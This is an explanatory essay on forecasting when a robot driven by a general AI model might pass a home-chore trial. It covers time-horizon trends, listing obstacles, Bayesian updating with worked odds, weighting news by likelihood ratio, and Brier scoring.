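A straight-line forecast would have been far too low in September 2026. Zhang and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.88% for GPT-5.5 on RoboDojo. They tested no earlier OpenAI model, but if one had scored zero, the line would have put the next model at 1.76% and reached Astra's actual 22.48% only after about 25 more models. Partial credit wouldn't have helped predict the jump either, because GPT-5.5 earned only 1.13 points out of 100. Some of the jump may have come earlier, with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released between GPT-5.5 and Astra and which Zhang and colleagues didn't test.

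It would be just as wrong to draw a new line through GPT-5.5 and Astra and expect another 22 points from the next model. One jump shows that jumps are possible, which is a reason to give a wider range of dates.

### Measuring robots by the length of their tasks

For software, METR measures progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete in half of its attempts. A task's length is how long it takes a person. As METR (2026) points out, the time horizon isn't how long an AI system can work alone.

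METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months, while the horizon for Tesla's self-driving software was doubling about every 20 months. The Tesla estimate started from the average driving time between disengagements, when the driver takes over. If failures are equally likely at every moment and come every *k* minutes on average, the chance of driving *t* minutes without one is *e*^(−*t*/*k*), which equals one half when *t* is about 0.69*k*.

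The same method gives a rough horizon for a robot. In the PhAIL bin-moving test, π0.5 needed help every 4 minutes and moved about 4.3 items in that time. A person moves 4.3 items in about 11.5 seconds. Multiplying that by 0.69 gives a horizon of 8 seconds. Using the robot's own time would give a horizon of almost 3 minutes and make a slow robot look more capable than it is.

Suppose a robot has an 8-second horizon in December 2026. At Tesla's rate of improvement, it would reach about 19 seconds by the end of 2028. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach about 10 minutes, the length of the longest chore in the home trial. The forecast depends almost entirely on which trend the forecaster borrows, and no robot trend is good enough to settle which one to use. METR looked at a simulated benchmark for robot arms, but had to use the length of the demonstrations instead of measured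 human times.

The nearest equivalent for robots is a qualitative scale in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026), which ranks robots by how much work people can hand over to them: a single movement skill, a complete task, a workflow of connected tasks, or a continuing role such as making breakfast every day. The paper places current robots at the task level. Evidence for workflows comes mostly from company demonstrations, such as an hour of laundry-room work by the start-up Dyna Robotics. Grid Robotics knows of no robot that has held a role in an unstructured place without people stepping in to fix things.

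The home trial requires only separate tasks, so robots can pass it without climbing the ladder, but they need to do many more kinds of task in many more homes. A robot that did one chore for ten hours would be impressive but could still fail the trial.

Forecasts based on a well-measured trend can still be wrong. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes forecasting AI's software skills for 2026. The leading model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours, and the trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. About a month later, the researcher thought the forecasts were much too conservative.

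### Listing the obstacles

The third starting point is to list what still has to happen and estimate a time or probability for each item. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) provides material for such a list by rating robots on individual tasks, using five levels from early research to production. In February 2026, laundry folding and tidying were the household tasks closest to real use. Cooking had the widest gap between demonstrations and the full task, and nobody had shown a robot closing and carrying out a trash bag from start to finish.

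They found that the main obstacle was transfer, the ability to handle new places, objects and tasks without extensive retraining. Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but that would usually be fast enough for the home trial.

A list of obstacles can make a forecast too late or too early. Some items may be unnecessary, as force sensing turned out to be for inserting a key, and others may be missing, because people rarely think of every way a project can stall. Forecasters also tend to add up the times as if the work had to happen in sequence. If better hands take 18 months, transfer 24 and a trial 12, the total is 54 months in sequence, but 36 if engineers work on hands and transfer at the same time.

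Here is a forecast built this way, with invented probabilities. There is a 40% chance that a robot will be good enough by early 2028. If one is, there is a 60% chance that a tester will finish a trial and publish the results by the deadline. If that happens, there is a 65% chance that the robot will pass. Multiplying these gives about 16%, which the forecaster lowers to 15% because the base rate is 5%.

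Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. A tester is much more likely to organize a trial once a promising robot exists, so using the overall chance of a trial would make the result too low.

The criteria's second milestone also requires the passing robot to be run by a general-purpose model, so it can't be more likely than the first. If the first milestone has a 15% probability and 60% of passing robots would use such a model, the second has a 9% probability.

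### Revising the forecast by odds

The odds of an event are the chance that it will happen divided by the chance that it won't. For example, a made-up forecast of 15% has odds of 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. To revise the forecast with Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies these odds by the probability of seeing the new evidence if the event will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event won't.

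Suppose an outside group announces in 2027 that a robot did well in unseen homes. The forecaster thinks such an announcement had a 60% chance of appearing if a robot will pass by the end of 2028, and a 20% chance otherwise. The announcement is three times as likely in the first case, so the odds of a pass rise from 0.18 to 0.53. Dividing 0.53 by 1.53 gives a probability of about 35%.

Five months later, the same group shows the same model doing well in a few more homes. After the first result, this was likely whether or not a robot will pass the full trial, with a probability of perhaps 90% if one will and 75% if none will. The odds are therefore multiplied by 90/75, or 1.2, and the forecast rises to about 39%. Someone who treated the second demonstration as independent of the first would multiply the odds by three again and arrive at about 61%.

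Most of the jump from 39% to 61% comes from counting one discovery twice. Ten news articles about one speech by Wang Xingxing, for example, are one piece of evidence. The mistake is easy to make with Astra because its scores on RoboDojo, RoboLab and RoboMME came from different researchers, but all three measure the same model in simulators. The RoboColiseum results added more evidence because they showed that models from Anthropic and Google could do similar things.

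The rule also works when nothing happens. The chance that no outside group announces a good result in 2027 is 40% if the event is coming and 80% if it isn't. A year without such an announcement therefore halves the odds, and the forecast falls from 15% to about 8%. A forecaster who would go up to 35% on good news has to come down if there is none.

### Which news should move the forecast

News that would be much more likely if robots were close to passing than if they were not should change a forecast more than news that merely looks impressive. The factors below are invented and apply to each item considered separately.

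| News | Factor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders report high success on randomly drawn chores in unseen homes | 3 | very close to the event itself, and hard to produce with a weak robot |
| Robots in customers' homes need much less human help with the same work | 2 | covers failures that the company didn't choose to show |
| A developer reports much higher success in new homes and publishes every failure | 1.5 | real homes, but the developer chose the chores |
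| A new general model leads a simulated benchmark | 1.2 | little evidence about real contact, and the simulator may pause |
| An executive predicts an earlier date | 1.05 | executives benefit from optimism |
| A company releases another edited video | 1.02 | companies release videos whether or not their robots are reliable |
| The best robots do badly in an outside trial | 0.5 | unlikely if one of them is about to pass |

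Even ten edited videos would raise a 15% forecast only to about 18%, and less than that if several came from the same robot.

Intervention rates deserve more attention than they usually get. Brooks expects them to decide whether self-driving cars become profitable. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to cross at dark traffic signals. Requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked intersections. The service had looked fully autonomous to passengers, even though it relied on staff for some decisions. A home robot could have the same hidden dependence on people, so under the criteria it fails any chore in which someone steers it. Comparisons over time are fair only if the robots are doing the same work, because a company can also reduce interventions by giving them easier jobs.

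Forecasters also look for leading indicators, measurements that change before the event happens, such as partial progress on a task. In Anthropic's tests, newer models generally got further through a task before failing. But Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6, yet completed more tasks. GPT-5.5's tiny partial score also preceded the largest jump so far. A rise in partial progress is therefore a useful indicator, but a low score is poor evidence that success is far away.

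In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several indicators and deciding in advance which results will prompt a reassessment. For the home trial, suitable triggers would be an independent test in at least ten unseen homes, or a company publishing intervention rates for two quarters in a row. Deciding early makes it harder to ignore unwelcome results and keeps the forecaster from reacting to every video.

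### If AI speeds up its own development

Faster AI research could bring a robot that passes the test closer without making every step faster. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes a large revision, raising the probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%, which multiplies the odds by a little over two.

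The same factor would be too large for a robot forecast, because only part of the work is software. Suppose, again with invented times, that a robot that can pass needs 18 more months of software research, 8 months of work on hands and real-world data, and then a 6-month trial. The total is 32 months, so the result would come in about August 2029, after the deadline. If AI made the software research five times faster, the total would fall to under 18 months and the result would come in about May 2028. The other work would still take 14 months even if the software research were instant.

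Simulation can shorten some of the physical work. Grid Robotics cites an experiment in which a four-legged robot learned to walk on uneven ground in about 20 minutes, using thousands of simulated copies. But simulators are less reliable at modelling contact and soft objects such as duvets. Data from real robots is slow to collect. For one well-known dataset, 50 people took a year to collect 350 hours. Hardware changes can also undo progress. In another simulated test, severe changes to features such as camera mounting, calibration and gripper pads cut the average success rate of eight robot policies from 93% to 51%. Developers therefore have to keep testing on real machines.

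Manufacturing matters less for this question than for adoption, because a home trial needs only a few machines. *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that physical production will accelerate later and more slowly than AI research, so very fast AI progress could produce a robot that passes the trial years before most households could buy one.

### Scoring the forecast

When the question closes, the forecaster can calculate a Brier score, for which lower is better.

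| Forecast | Score if a robot passes | Score if none does |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 39% | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 61% | 0.15 | 0.37 |

When a forecast changes, its score should be an average weighted by how long each probability was held, so that nobody can get a good score by switching to 99% the day before the question resolves. A forecaster who spent ten months at 15%, five at 35% and the last ten at 39% would score 0.09 if no robot passed and 0.52 if one passed at the deadline.

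The person who double-counted the second demonstration, and spent the last ten months at 61%, would score 0.18 if a robot passed and 0.43 if none did. If a robot passed, this person would score better than someone who had counted the demonstration correctly. On average, though, double-counting leads to a worse score. When the evidence supports 39%, someone who reports 39% can expect a score of 0.24, while someone who reports 61% can expect 0.29.

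A forecaster can't tell skill from luck from one result, so it helps to forecast many smaller questions too, such as whether any outsider will test a robot in ten unseen homes by the end of 2027, or whether any company will publish its intervention rate. With enough answers, the forecaster can check calibration by seeing whether about 15% of the events given a 15% chance happened. Forecasts about the same few robots tend to be right or wrong together, so 20 of them provide less evidence than 20 unrelated ones.

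The wording of a forecast has to stay fixed throughout. Brooks has left the text and dates of his 2018 predictions unchanged and records what happened in a separate column. In 2026 he did relax one definition, agreeing to count taxi services with remote operators as driverless when judging his forecast that 50 US cities wouldn't have driverless taxis before 2028. That made the forecast easier to prove wrong. If the home-trial criteria turn out to have a loophole, the forecaster should still score the original question as written, then write a better one and give it a new probability.
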